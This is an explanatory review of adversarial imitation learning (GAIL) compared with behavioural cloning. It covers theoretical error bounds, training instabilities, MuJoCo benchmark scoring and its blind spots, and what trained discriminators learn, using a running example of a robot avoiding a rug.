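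The guarantee also weakens as the sum of the weights grows, and rewards with sharp boundaries can need a large sum. Many discriminators see position, but engineers often add a *gradient penalty*, which favours functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Suppose the squares are 10 centimetres wide and the discriminator's output can change by at most 1 per metre. The rug penalty drops from 0 to −1 within 10 centimetres, which is ten times too steep. The weights must therefore add up to 10, which makes the guarantee for the rug ten times weaker than for a reward that changes gradually over a metre.

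An unlimited discriminator would be no better. Two finite samples of continuous states practically never share an exact point, so such a discriminator could separate them perfectly and assign the maximum divergence even to a perfect imitator. Xu and colleagues prove that a simpler class of discriminators gives a more reliable estimate of the distance from a given number of samples, but the weights become larger. They tested gradient penalties of strength 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on three simulated running and hopping tasks, and 0.1 and 1 gave the best returns. Using fewer layers made no clear difference. They scored only the return, so the best setting for a speed reward may not be the best for keeping off a rug.

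### Errors over long runs

The same work compares how errors grow with the length of the task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards count over roughly 100 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ over roughly 1,000. Xu and colleagues prove that the gap in return is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \;\text{ for cloning}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{1-\gamma} \;\text{ for GAIL.}$$

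Going from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore multiplies the bound by 100 for cloning and by 10 for GAIL.

However, $\epsilon$ measures different things in the two bounds. For cloning, it is the difference between the clone's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. For GAIL, it is the divergence between their occupancy measures. In an example from the paper, a run begins at a fork, where one branch gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the other gives −1. The expert always takes the good branch. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if a clone takes the bad branch one time in ten, its return is on average 19.8 lower than the expert's. But the fork accounts for 1% of the expert's discounted time, so the clone's average error rate on the expert's states is 0.1%. The occupancy measures differ far more, because the clone spends about 10% of its time on a branch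 the expert never enters.

GAIL's $\epsilon$ thus already includes the consequences of a mistake, and it is harder to make small. Xu and colleagues say the bounds do not mean GAIL is better overall. In their experiments, cloning fell behind GAIL as the horizon grew when given three demonstrations, but it was competitive when given plenty.

The square root also makes GAIL's guarantee weak when the learner nearly matches the expert. The robot from the previous section that spends 1% of its time on the rug has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.007 from the driver. By a standard inequality, a divergence of that size guarantees only that the learner spends at most about 8 percentage points more time than the expert in any region. The divergence alone therefore can't rule out a robot that spends 8% of its time on the rug.

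### Why one demonstration can be enough

General bounds of this kind guarantee little until there are many demonstrations, but GAIL does well on some tasks with just one. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) seeks to explain this by analysing a learner that minimises the total absolute difference between its own visit frequencies and those in the demonstrations, step by step. The analysis assumes a finite number of states, a deterministic expert, and a learner that knows how actions change the state. It also assumes that in a "good" state, only the expert's action earns a reward and keeps the learner among the good states. Any other action leads to a "bad" state, which the learner can never leave and where it earns nothing. This setup is modelled on a simulated hopping robot that falls over.

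With rewards of at most 1 per step, $|S|$ states and $N$ demonstrations, the expected gap in return is then at most of the order of

$$\min\Big\{1, \sqrt{|S|/N}\Big\},$$

whatever the length of the run. A learner with a single demonstration loses about one step's reward at most.

A two-step example in the paper shows why. Runs are equally likely to start in either of two good states. Both demonstrations happen to start in the first, so there is no record of what the expert does when a run starts in the second. A clone guesses between two actions there, so a quarter of its runs go wrong and lose both rewards, for an average loss of 0.5. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the adversarial learner takes the expert's action in the unrecorded situation. The mismatch at the first step does not depend on $\beta$, but the mismatch at the second step does, because a wrong action takes the learner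 to a bad state that the expert never visits. The total mismatch is $2 - \beta$, which is smallest at $\beta = 1$, so the learner can find the right action without a recording of it.

In a simulated task with 20 states and one demonstration of 1,000 steps, the clone lost 998.9 of a possible 1,000 and the adversarial learner lost 0.7. With runs of 2,000 steps, the adversarial learner still lost 0.7. On the simulated hopper, also with one demonstration, the clone lost 2,543 and the adversarial learner lost 33.

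The 20-state comparison puts cloning at a disadvantage. The clone learned a separate policy for each time step, so the demonstration showed it the right action for only one state per step. A clone with a single policy for all steps would probably have seen nearly every good state in so long a run.

The result does cover one kind of implicit behaviour. It proves that a learner can infer that it should keep out of a region solely from the fact that the demonstrations never enter it, as long as the region is a trap. The rug is not a trap, because a robot that drives onto it can be back on the driver's squares a few steps later. Little mismatch builds up, so the proof does not apply.

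Xu and colleagues also analyse the opposite extreme, in which actions have no effect on later states. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and stays there, and the driver always flashes a lamp. Of ten demonstrations, four are from the first room and six from the second. Whatever the robot does, it is in the first room half the time. The total mismatch is 0.2 if it always flashes the lamp, and also 0.2 if it flashes the lamp only 80% of the time in the first room. The objective therefore scores the two policies equally, even though the lamp flashes in every demonstration and a clone would copy that. On tasks like this, the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

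The tie comes from using absolute differences. Under GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence, always flashing gives 0.010 and flashing 80% of the time gives 0.074, so an ideal GAIL learner would keep the habit in this example. However, Xu and colleagues note, with numerical results, that GAIL's gap may also depend on run length in such tasks. A habit without consequences doesn't affect later steps, so the learner has to pick it up from how often the action itself occurs.

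### The case for cloning

Two replies have narrowed the gap between cloning and GAIL. The first is the result of Foster and colleagues on the logarithmic loss. If the expert is deterministic and the clone, which shares parameters across time steps, comes from a set $\Pi$ of policies that contains the expert's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap in return after $n$ demonstrations is at most

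$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. With rewards of up to 1 per step, $R$ is at most the length of the run, $H$, so the dependence is linear. They also construct a task with two states on which every imitation method has a gap of at least the order of $H/n$, even if it can query the expert. Learners that can practise in the environment may still do better on particular classes of problem, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge.

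An intermediate step of their proof matters more for implicit behaviour, because it bounds the probability that the clone departs from the expert *anywhere* in a run by $8\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 demonstrations, this probability is at most 1.3%. The other runs, at least 98.7%, contain only actions the expert would have taken, so they keep all the expert's habits, rewarded or not. GAIL's guarantee covers only the rewards that its discriminator can express. The cloning bound, however, assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, which nobody can verify for a human driver.

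*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined ValueDice, an adversarial method that can learn from demonstrations alone and had beaten cloning. With weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert from one complete demonstration on simulated locomotion tasks. Earlier comparisons, including Ho and Ermon's, had used thinned demonstrations. Thinning removes states the clone could have learned from but does little harm to adversarial methods. The tasks also have almost deterministic physics and a narrow range of starting positions, so a clone that starts on the recorded path tends to stay on it.

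This fits poorly with the 2,543 that the same group's clone lost on the hopper. Regularisation and data preparation can evidently matter as much as the choice between cloning and an adversarial method.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with one demonstration and no practice in the environment, minimising the absolute differences between the learner's and the demonstrator's visit frequencies gives exactly the clone's policy. The adversarial learner's advantage over the clone therefore comes from practice, which lets it learn where actions missing from the demonstration lead.

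The table compares the four main results, leaving out constants and logarithms. All of them assume a deterministic expert and rewards of up to 1 per step.

| Learner | Conditions | Gap in return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Separate policy for each step | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ | Earlier result cited by Xu and colleagues (2022) |
| Cloning | Shared parameters, expert's policy in $\Pi$ | $H \ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ | Foster and colleagues |
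| Adversarial, absolute differences | Any task with finitely many states | $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/N}$ | Xu and colleagues (2022) |
| Adversarial, absolute differences | Every mistake is fatal | $\min\{1, \sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/N}\}$ | Xu and colleagues (2022) |

Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues show that, when cloning such experts, the gap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Recent adversarial methods have the same worst case. One of them, in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), learns a model of the environment and needs less data when there is little randomness.

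Zhou and colleagues get a faster rate, $1/K + 1/N$ for $K$ practice runs and $N$ demonstrations, even when the expert's choices vary. Their algorithm penalises large values of the learned reward and departures from a reference policy. If the reference policy chooses actions uniformly at random, the second penalty amounts to GAIL's entropy term. The fast rate applies to the objective with both penalties included, and the best policy under that objective may not be the expert's. The slower lower bounds still hold for the gap in return without the penalties. The guarantee also requires many practice runs, since the bound on $K$ grows with the fifth power of the run's length.

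### Exploding gradients

Even with enough data and a good discriminator, training can fail. *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested five versions of GAIL on three simulated locomotion tasks, with 11 runs of each. Three versions used deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and over 36% of their runs failed. The two versions with stochastic policies always converged, but about ten times more slowly than the deterministic runs that succeeded.

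The researchers blame the reward $-\ln(1-D)$. A deterministic policy that misses the expert's action even slightly gives the expert's action zero probability. The best discriminator then outputs nearly 1 for the expert's state-action pair, and this reward grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1. They prove that the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each policy update, can grow without bound as the policy's randomness goes to zero. On the simulated walker, the gradients exploded in four of 11 runs of one deterministic version.

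To fix this, they capped the reward at 5, which made that version much more reliable. The incentive is still strong under the cap. At a window that the expert always visits and the learner hardly ever does, the learner can still earn 5, about seven times the 0.69 it gets where the two match.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ is more stable than $-\ln(1-D)$ because it exceeds any given limit over a narrower range of $D$. The range is only slightly narrower, though. With a limit of 5, it starts at $D = 0.99331$ instead of $0.99326$, so something else probably explains the stability.

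An exploding gradient is at least easy to notice, because the return collapses to near zero. It ruins rewarded and unrewarded behaviour together.

### Training that does not settle

Training runs that look successful can still fail to converge to the expert's policy. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) uses differential equations to describe how the policy and the discriminator change during training. The desired end point is a policy equal to the expert's and a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere. Training can converge there only if the point is an *equilibrium*, where both rates of change are zero. The discriminator's rate is zero, but the policy's is not, because the entropy term still pushes the policy towards more random behaviour than the expert's, so even a policy that starts as a perfect copy drifts away.

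The size of this effect depends on the entropy weight $\lambda$. If the driver always goes round the rug, minimising $D_{JS} - \lambda H$ for that single choice gives a policy that drives over it with probability of about $2^{-1/\lambda}$. This is 3% for $\lambda = 0.2$, 0.1% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and one in a million for $\lambda = 0.05$. Luo and colleagues note that the desired point is an equilibrium again with $\lambda = 0$, Ho and Ermon's usual setting. They keep the entropy term because it helps exploration and prevents overfitting.

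An equilibrium can also be unstable, with the policy and discriminator circling it or moving away from it. In control theory, a *controller* is a term added to a system to push it back towards the desired point. Luo and colleagues add one controller for the policy and one for the discriminator, and prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The proof covers only a simplified problem in which each run lasts one step. Its equations also treat each action's probability separately, without requiring the probabilities in a state to add up to 1.

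The policy controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical method, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator controller, a penalty of $\tfrac{k}{2}(D - \tfrac12)^2$ that pulls the discriminator's output towards one half. This version has no convergence guarantee.

The penalty could weaken a prohibition if $k$ is large. On the rug, where the driver never goes, the best discriminator outputs 0 without the penalty and also with $k = 0.1$ or $k = 1$. With $k = 10$, the strongest setting the researchers tried, the best output rises to 0.35. This raises the reward $-\ln(1-D)$ on the rug from 0 to 0.43, compared with 0.69 on squares where robot and driver match. The researchers found that all three settings reached the expert's return sooner and with less oscillation than plain GAIL, but they did not test the effect on forbidden regions.

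Luo and colleagues ran their main experiments on five simulated control tasks with four demonstrations, adding the penalty to GAIL-DAC, a more data-efficient variant of GAIL. With the penalty, the return oscillated over a range less than a third as wide on the walker and about a tenth as wide on the four-legged ant. Training converged five times faster on the hopper and twice as fast on the cheetah. On a reaching arm, the return without the penalty kept spiking even after it had matched the expert's, so the final policy's behaviour could depend on when training stopped.

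In a separate comparison with the original form of GAIL, the penalty brought the average return to between 99% and just over 100% of the expert's on all five tasks. Without it, GAIL reached 87% on the ant task and 95% to 99% on the other four.

The researchers also measured how far the learner's states were from the expert's, which few GAIL papers report. They recorded 100 runs of each policy and computed the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the learner's states would have to move to match the expert's. Towards the end of training, the distance for the controlled version was less than half that for plain GAIL-DAC on all five tasks. Part of the mismatch in ordinary adversarial training can therefore be avoided without more demonstrations or a larger discriminator. The measure combines every coordinate of the state into one number and ignores the order of states, so it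 cannot show which of the expert's habits the uncontrolled policies had lost.

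## What scores on control benchmarks show and what they leave out

Most studies of GAIL report only each trained policy's average return, measured on the same few simulated robots. GAIL scores very well, but the tasks reward little except moving forward without falling over, so a high return doesn't show how much else the policy has copied.

### What the tasks reward

The standard tasks run in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane. Hopper has one leg, Walker two and Ant four, and Humanoid has a torso, arms and legs. At each step the policy receives the positions and velocities of the body parts and chooses a torque for each motorised joint. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) counted 66 test environments in the literature.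 Six of them, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, accounted for more than 80% of uses, and 42 appeared only once.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the official description of that task, the reward at each step is the forward speed minus a small charge for large torques. A run always lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. With $x_t$ the position along the track and $a_t$ the torques, the total over a run is

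$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} \left(\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.05} - 0.1\,\|a_t\|^2\right) = 20\,(x_{1000}-x_0) - 0.1\sum_{t=0}^{999}\|a_t\|^2.$$

These studies usually score a finished policy without discounting, so the intermediate positions cancel and the return depends only on how far the cheetah gets and how much torque it uses. A cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second for 40 seconds and stands still for 10 covers 200 metres and gets 4,000 points for the distance, the same as one that runs at a steady 4 metres per second for all 50 seconds.

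The other tasks also reward forward movement, but there a fall ends the run. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* and the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* describe a further payment for each step the robot stays up:

| Task | Points per step for staying up | Points per metre forward | The run ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 20 | never |
| Ant | 1 | 20 | torso height leaves 0.2 to 1.0 metres |
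| Humanoid | 5 | 83 | torso height leaves 1.0 to 2.0 metres |

Only movement along one axis counts towards the score. An ant that drifts 20 metres to the side scores the same as one that walks straight, if both get equally far forward with the same effort.

### Demonstrations and normalised scores

The expert in these studies is usually another program. Ho and Ermon trained theirs with TRPO on the task's own reward, and Orsini and colleagues used soft actor-critic for the running tasks. Such an expert has its own gait, but any habit that doesn't help the return is a by-product of training, and nobody knows in advance which habits to look for in the imitator.

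Both groups then thinned the recordings. Ho and Ermon kept about 50 state-action pairs from each run, and Orsini and colleagues kept every twentieth pair. Thinning puts cloning at a disadvantage, and it can also delete a short habit from the data. Suppose an expert ant pauses once in every run, for five steps (a quarter of a second). If the thinning starts at a random step, each recording has a 1/4 chance of including part of the pause. The chance that every recording misses it is 32% with four demonstrations and 4% with 11.

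To compare tasks, researchers put returns on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{G_{\text{learner}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{expert}} - G_{\text{random}}}.$$

Scores are scaled so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and the expert gets 1. A poor imitator can still score well above 0. With Ho and Ermon's reference values and the current rewards, an ant that stands still for the whole run scores 0.25, and a humanoid scores about 0.52 just for staying upright without getting anywhere.

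Gavenski and colleagues point out that the scale also does not account for the teacher's quality. If solving the task requires a return of 100 and the teacher gets 75, a learner that gets 75 still scores 1. They add that a score above 1 may mean that the learner has not learned the teacher's exact behaviour.

### GAIL's scores in 2016

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and with two older apprenticeship methods. The table shows some of their results, converted to the common scale, for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations for each robot. "Feature matching" is the method that matches average feature values.

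| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | Cloning | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 1.01 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| | 25 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| | 25 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 4 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| | 25 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Ant | 4 | 0.76 | 0.39 | −0.46 |
| | 25 | 0.98 | 0.77 | −1.18 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1.07 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| | 240 | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

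On HalfCheetah, GAIL achieved a return of 4,516 from four demonstrations, which contain only about 200 state-action pairs in total. The expert's return was 4,463, and the behavioural cloning policy's was −494. GAIL was less reliable on Walker with the same amount of data. Its return averaged 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848, so many runs must have fallen far short of the expert's 6,717.

Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, the simulated reaching arm. With four demonstrations, the clone's return was −11 and GAIL's was −67, worse than the −43 of a random policy. With 11 demonstrations, GAIL caught up. On three small classic control problems, GAIL did well from a single demonstration. In one of them, balancing a pole, it scored the maximum of 200 points, while the clone averaged 72. In Ho and Ermon's own figures, feature matching scored very slightly higher than GAIL in a few cases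 on these three problems, although they write that GAIL always beat the other methods there.

Feature matching scored 0.53 and 0.54 on Humanoid, close to the score for staying upright without going anywhere. With 240 demonstrations, its returns varied by only about 25 points between runs, so the policy probably stood nearly still. It scored above 0.5 despite losing the expert's most obvious behaviour, moving forward.

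GAIL's best Humanoid policy scored higher than the expert and varied far less. The expert's return averaged 9,575 with a standard deviation of 1,751, while the imitator's averaged 10,362 with a standard deviation of 61. On Walker with 11 demonstrations, the standard deviations were 846 for the expert and 39 for GAIL. A perfect copy would have bad runs as often as the expert, but these imitators had almost none. This mismatch raises the average return, so it looks like a success when only averages are compared. The sampled demonstrations may have included few bad runs, but the form of GAIL's reward is another likely cause.

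### What half a million agents showed

The large study by Orsini and colleagues used ten tasks, each with 11 demonstrations. Five used the MuJoCo robots, and the other five used a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers in a nail. The door and hammer tasks each counted twice, once with demonstrations from a trained program and once with demonstrations from a person.

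Orsini and colleagues drew all the settings at random, whereas most comparisons of this kind change one setting and hold the rest fixed, so their results can depend on the fixed values. They first trained more than 120,000 agents while varying 57 settings, then removed the clearly poor options and trained more than 250,000 agents while varying 43. Each agent's score was its average return at ten points during training, which favoured settings that learn quickly. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of scores among the agents that used it, roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 13 random attempts.

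Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward form or reinforcement learning algorithm, though whether it helped or hurt depended on the task. *Off-policy* algorithms, which reuse old experience, needed much less practice than PPO, a relative of TRPO that learns almost entirely from fresh runs. A discriminator with one hidden layer worked best. Regularising it made little difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, but it helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training.

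The study also explains part of GAIL's success on robots that can fall. GAIL's reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, is always positive, so where a fall ends the run, it favours staying up whether or not the policy moves like the expert. One remedy is to add an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that follows the end of a run, so that the time after the end also carries reward. On the five tasks where good behaviour makes runs longer, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other reward forms, but this advantage disappeared when the absorbing state was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that, without the absorbing state, much of the learning comes from the bias towards longer runs and not from imitation.

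The 2016 algorithm used the always-positive reward and had no absorbing state. Some of its success on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid may therefore come from a built-in bias towards not falling, which would also explain why the imitator had fewer bad runs than the expert. HalfCheetah runs never end early, so this bias can't account for the score of 1.01 there. That score is the clearest evidence from the 2016 running tasks that GAIL copies the expert's behaviour.

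### Human demonstrations

On the door and hammer tasks, adversarial methods needed more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates when the demonstrations came from a person rather than a trained program. They also did better if the discriminator ignored the actions. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's idiosyncrasies than to a program's. They don't generalise from two tasks about which settings suit human data, but they conclude that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

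A smaller, more regularised discriminator may be less able to detect a person's idiosyncrasies, including habits that someone might want the robot to keep. The study measured only the return, so it can't show whether the settings that raised the return also removed those habits.

Some of the difficulty came from the set-up. The person decided when the task was finished, but the learner always had to act for 200 steps, so matching the person's states exactly may have been impossible. People also pause to think, so in the same state they sometimes wait and sometimes act. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the person may have stopped slightly before that. An imitator that stopped there too would get a lower return than one that opened the door fully.

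### A recommendation that changed

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, re-implemented six methods and found that GAIL performed well with every amount of data they tried. The first version of their paper, from 2021, had recommended considering non-adversarial methods. Its abstract calls GAIL difficult to apply in practice, partly because adversarial training is unstable. Nearly everything about the experiments changed between the two versions:

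| | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | Soft actor-critic (off-policy) |
| Simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
| Demonstrations | Medium quality, every twentieth step | Expert quality, every step |
| Strongest method overall | GMMIL | GAIL |

GMMIL, the winner in 2021, has no trained discriminator. It uses a fixed similarity measure to reward state-action pairs that resemble the expert's and differ from the learner's own. In 2023, Arulkumaran and Lillrank could not get GMMIL or two other non-adversarial methods to work off-policy, although the on-policy versions had worked in their earlier code. They suspect a fundamental problem with switching to off-policy training. With five demonstrations on Ant, GMMIL's return was 575, compared with 5,439 for GAIL.

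GAIL held up much better after the switch, presumably because other researchers had spent years improving adversarial methods. The tuning for GAIL could choose among several regularisers, loss functions and reward forms, including those of AIRL and FAIRL, so "GAIL" here refers more to a family of methods than to the 2016 algorithm. The new result shows that the improved family is a good choice with modern reinforcement learning, but not that adversarial training is better in principle, because the simulator, the data and the learning algorithm all changed together.

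Two non-adversarial methods also did well in 2023. AdRIL gives a fixed positive reward to the expert's state-action pairs and a negative one to pairs from the learner's older policies. It is simpler than GAIL and roughly matched it with 25 demonstrations. PWIL rewards the learner for staying close to the expert's state-action pairs. With only five demonstrations, it was about level with GAIL on Hopper and close to it on HalfCheetah.

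Cloning depended heavily on the amount of data:

| Task | Cloning, 5 demonstrations | GAIL, 5 | Cloning, 25 | GAIL, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 588 | 5,439 | 4,698 | 5,558 |
| HalfCheetah | 52 | 11,239 | 5,551 | 11,392 |
| Hopper | 701 | 3,518 | 3,272 | 3,468 |
| Walker | 909 | 5,110 | 4,956 | 5,056 |

These demonstrations were complete runs. Arulkumaran and Lillrank object to thinning because the steps kept from four thinned runs cover more of the state space than the same number of consecutive steps from one run, and because in practice most of the effort goes into collecting runs. They recommend always including behavioural cloning as a baseline.

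### How the evaluation selects for return

Researchers also use the task's own reward to choose a method's settings. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave each method 30 trials for each amount of data and selected settings by their worst return across the four robots. Orsini and colleagues also used return to decide which options to keep after the first round. If two settings earn equal returns and only one preserves a habit, selecting by return doesn't favour either. If the habit slightly lowers return, as going round the rug does, selecting by return favours settings that lose it. A published policy may therefore lack a habit that the same method would have preserved with other settings.

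How researchers average scores can also hide rare lapses. Arulkumaran and Lillrank use the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but if a robot failed disastrously in one run out of forty, that run would be dropped too.

Benchmark scores come from a deterministic version of each policy, without the random variation its actions had during training. Orsini and colleagues found that removing this variation improves the return. But the discriminator compared the expert with the noisy policy, so the deterministic policy may visit different states from the one that was trained to match the expert.

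### Same return, different places

By default, the policy's observations in HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid include the robot's speed and posture but not its horizontal position. The Farama Foundation describes this as a way to encourage "position-agnostic behavior".

The observations in Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments also left out the robot's position, so their discriminator received no direct information about where the robot was. They list 17 observation entries for HalfCheetah, the same number as in the current version. Their counts of 111 for Ant and 376 for Humanoid also match the current ones after adding back some always-zero entries that the current version omits.

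Suppose an expert ant uses a position sensor and always swerves round a patch of ground 100 metres from the start. An imitator with the standard observations, which omit position, might learn to swerve about as often as the expert, but it could not learn where. Its return could still equal the expert's. This failure would come from the observations rather than from adversarial training, so high scores on these tasks are not evidence for or against GAIL's ability to learn behaviour that depends on location. The discriminator does receive joint angles and speeds, so it could detect a habit of gait, such as an expert always leading with the same leg, but the return doesn't measure whether the imitator shares that habit.

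Gavenski and colleagues list several alternatives to the return, including the distance between the learner's and the teacher's trajectories. A small difference early in a run can shift everything that follows, so this distance can be large even when the behaviour is similar. Comparing distributions of states avoids having to line up the steps. Luo and colleagues did this for C-GAIL with the Wasserstein distance.

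Even the Wasserstein distance can be very small when the robot has lapsed. Suppose the squares of the robot's room are 10 centimetres wide, and the robot spends 1% of its time on the rug that the driver would have spent on the squares beside it. Measured on position alone, the distance is 1% of 10 centimetres, or 1 millimetre. A robot that kept off the rug but always stood 2 millimetres to one side of the driver's path would have a distance of 2 millimetres, twice as large.

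Counts of specific events are more informative here. Gavenski and colleagues found driving studies that report traffic infractions, time to collision and the distance to the car in front. A reward function could include all of these, but reporting them separately shows which part of the behaviour went wrong. Other studies ask people to judge whether a video shows a human or a program, which can reveal habits that nobody thought to count. Such judgements are expensive and have become less common.

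### A recent benchmark with human judges

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a robotics benchmark, combines automatic scores with human judgement. A person performs a task on video, such as making tea, and a robot has to do the same in its own scene. None of the nine models tested was trained with GAIL, but the benchmark addresses which parts of a demonstration the imitator should preserve, a question that a return leaves open.

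How a robot should copy a demonstration depends on how much its scene differs from the demonstrated one. If the scenes are identical, the robot should reproduce the motion. If the objects are in other places, it should bring them to the same final state by whatever path works. If loose tea leaves replace the tea bag, it should still make tea. If there is only matcha powder, which is mixed instead of steeped, it should serve the same purpose in a different way. By this standard, going round a rug is part of a faithful copy in an identical room, but it may not be if the room has been rearranged.

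The automatic scores are the share of runs in which the robot reaches the goal and the average share of ordered sub-goals that it completes. A model called OpenVLA reached the goal in 29% of simulated runs on tasks from its training data but completed 60% of the sub-goals, so the second score distinguishes partial success from complete failure. Neither score would change if the robot took an unwanted route between sub-goals.

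The human judges watch the demonstration next to two anonymous robots, rate each robot's imitation from 0 to 10, and choose the better one. In real-world tests of four fine-tuned models, the average rating was about 6.2 at the first three levels and 5.6 at the fourth, while success fell from around 40% to 29%. The two averages fell together, and they don't identify robots that finish the task while imitating badly. A judge could notice that a robot had crossed a rug, but no question covers a particular habit, and only one judge answers each comparison.

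### Detecting a lost habit

A direct test needs a demonstrator with a known habit that the reward does not measure, so that researchers can compare how often the habit occurs in the demonstrations and in the imitator's runs. The MuJoCo tasks are easy to adapt for this, and some researchers have added forbidden areas to them. Researchers can read the robot's position from the simulator at every step, but the policy observes it only if a setting is turned on. Without that setting, the test would only confirm that a policy can't copy a habit that depends on information it doesn't have.

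Training a second group of imitators on an expert without the habit also helps show whether the first group learned it. An ant that has learned to run straight ahead will stay out of a patch to the left of its track whether or not the expert was avoiding that patch. If both groups enter the patch equally often, the first group's low number of entries is not evidence that it learned to avoid the patch. Researchers should also choose their settings without looking at the return or the habit, for example by comparing the imitator's states with demonstrations not used in training.

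Gavenski and colleagues report that some studies use the same random seed for the teacher and the learner, so the test can repeat starting conditions from the demonstrations. A policy could then reproduce a habit from a familiar start but fail to do so from any other.

Finally, rare lapses take many runs to find. Ho and Ermon averaged over 50 runs. If a robot crosses the rug in one run out of forty, there is a 28% chance that 50 runs contain no crossing, and a 78% chance that ten runs contain none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one crossing takes 119 runs. Those runs cover only one trained policy, and one trained from different random weights may behave differently. For the running robots, Ho and Ermon's figures appear to come from a single policy for each number of demonstrations. A test for lost habits would have to train several policies and report the number of lapses for each.

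## Which features the discriminator learns

A GAIL policy learns about the demonstrations only through the discriminator's output, so it can acquire a habit only if the discriminator responds to it. Few researchers have checked what their trained discriminators respond to. Some of them found features of the task, and others found cues unrelated to the task.

### Closeness to the ball

Klask is a tabletop game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a peg and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulation of a robot that plays the game. The state consists of 12 numbers, the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball, and an action sets the speed of the player's peg in two directions. The expert is a program trained with PPO against earlier versions of itself. Its reward came from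 goals, the ball's speed, the ball's distance to the goal and how close the peg stayed to the ball. All but the goal reward shrank over training.

To see what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues varied the distance between peg and ball in validation recordings of the expert, holding the rest of the state fixed. The discriminator's output fell with every increase in distance, giving a Spearman rank correlation of −1.0. So the discriminator had learned, from examples alone, a feature that the expert was rewarded for.

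However, the discriminator's output varied only between 0.50 and 0.52. The reward $-\ln(1-D)$ was therefore 0.74 next to the ball and 0.69 far from it. The policy did not learn to chase the ball and settled into passive play near the centre of the board. The table compares this policy with one cloned from human play. A round ends with a goal, with a peg in a goal or after 250 steps.

| | Clone against itself | GAIL against itself | GAIL against clone |
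|---|---|---|---|
| Goals scored per round | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Goals ratio | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Rounds that ran out of time | 47% | 31% | 38% |
| Rounds that ended with the player's peg in a goal | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| Average length in steps | 147 | 104 | 128 |

If the ratio is goals scored to goals conceded, a policy that plays itself should get about 1 however good it is. The 1.36 is therefore more informative, and it means GAIL's policy beat the clone despite playing passively. Each method's figures come from a single trained policy, so another training run could look different.

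A perfect match would also produce an output near one half. Here the match was clearly poor, so the flat output points to a weak discriminator, which classified only 55% to 60% of steps correctly.

Sohm and colleagues note that the expert's speed commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Training did not correct this fivefold difference. The discriminator may therefore have told the policy from the expert by speed alone, and the researchers do not treat the narrow range of outputs as a proven cause of the poor play. But a classifier that made full use of speed would be right nearly every time, far above 60%. The researchers froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's steps passed 75%, which may have kept it from making full use of speed.

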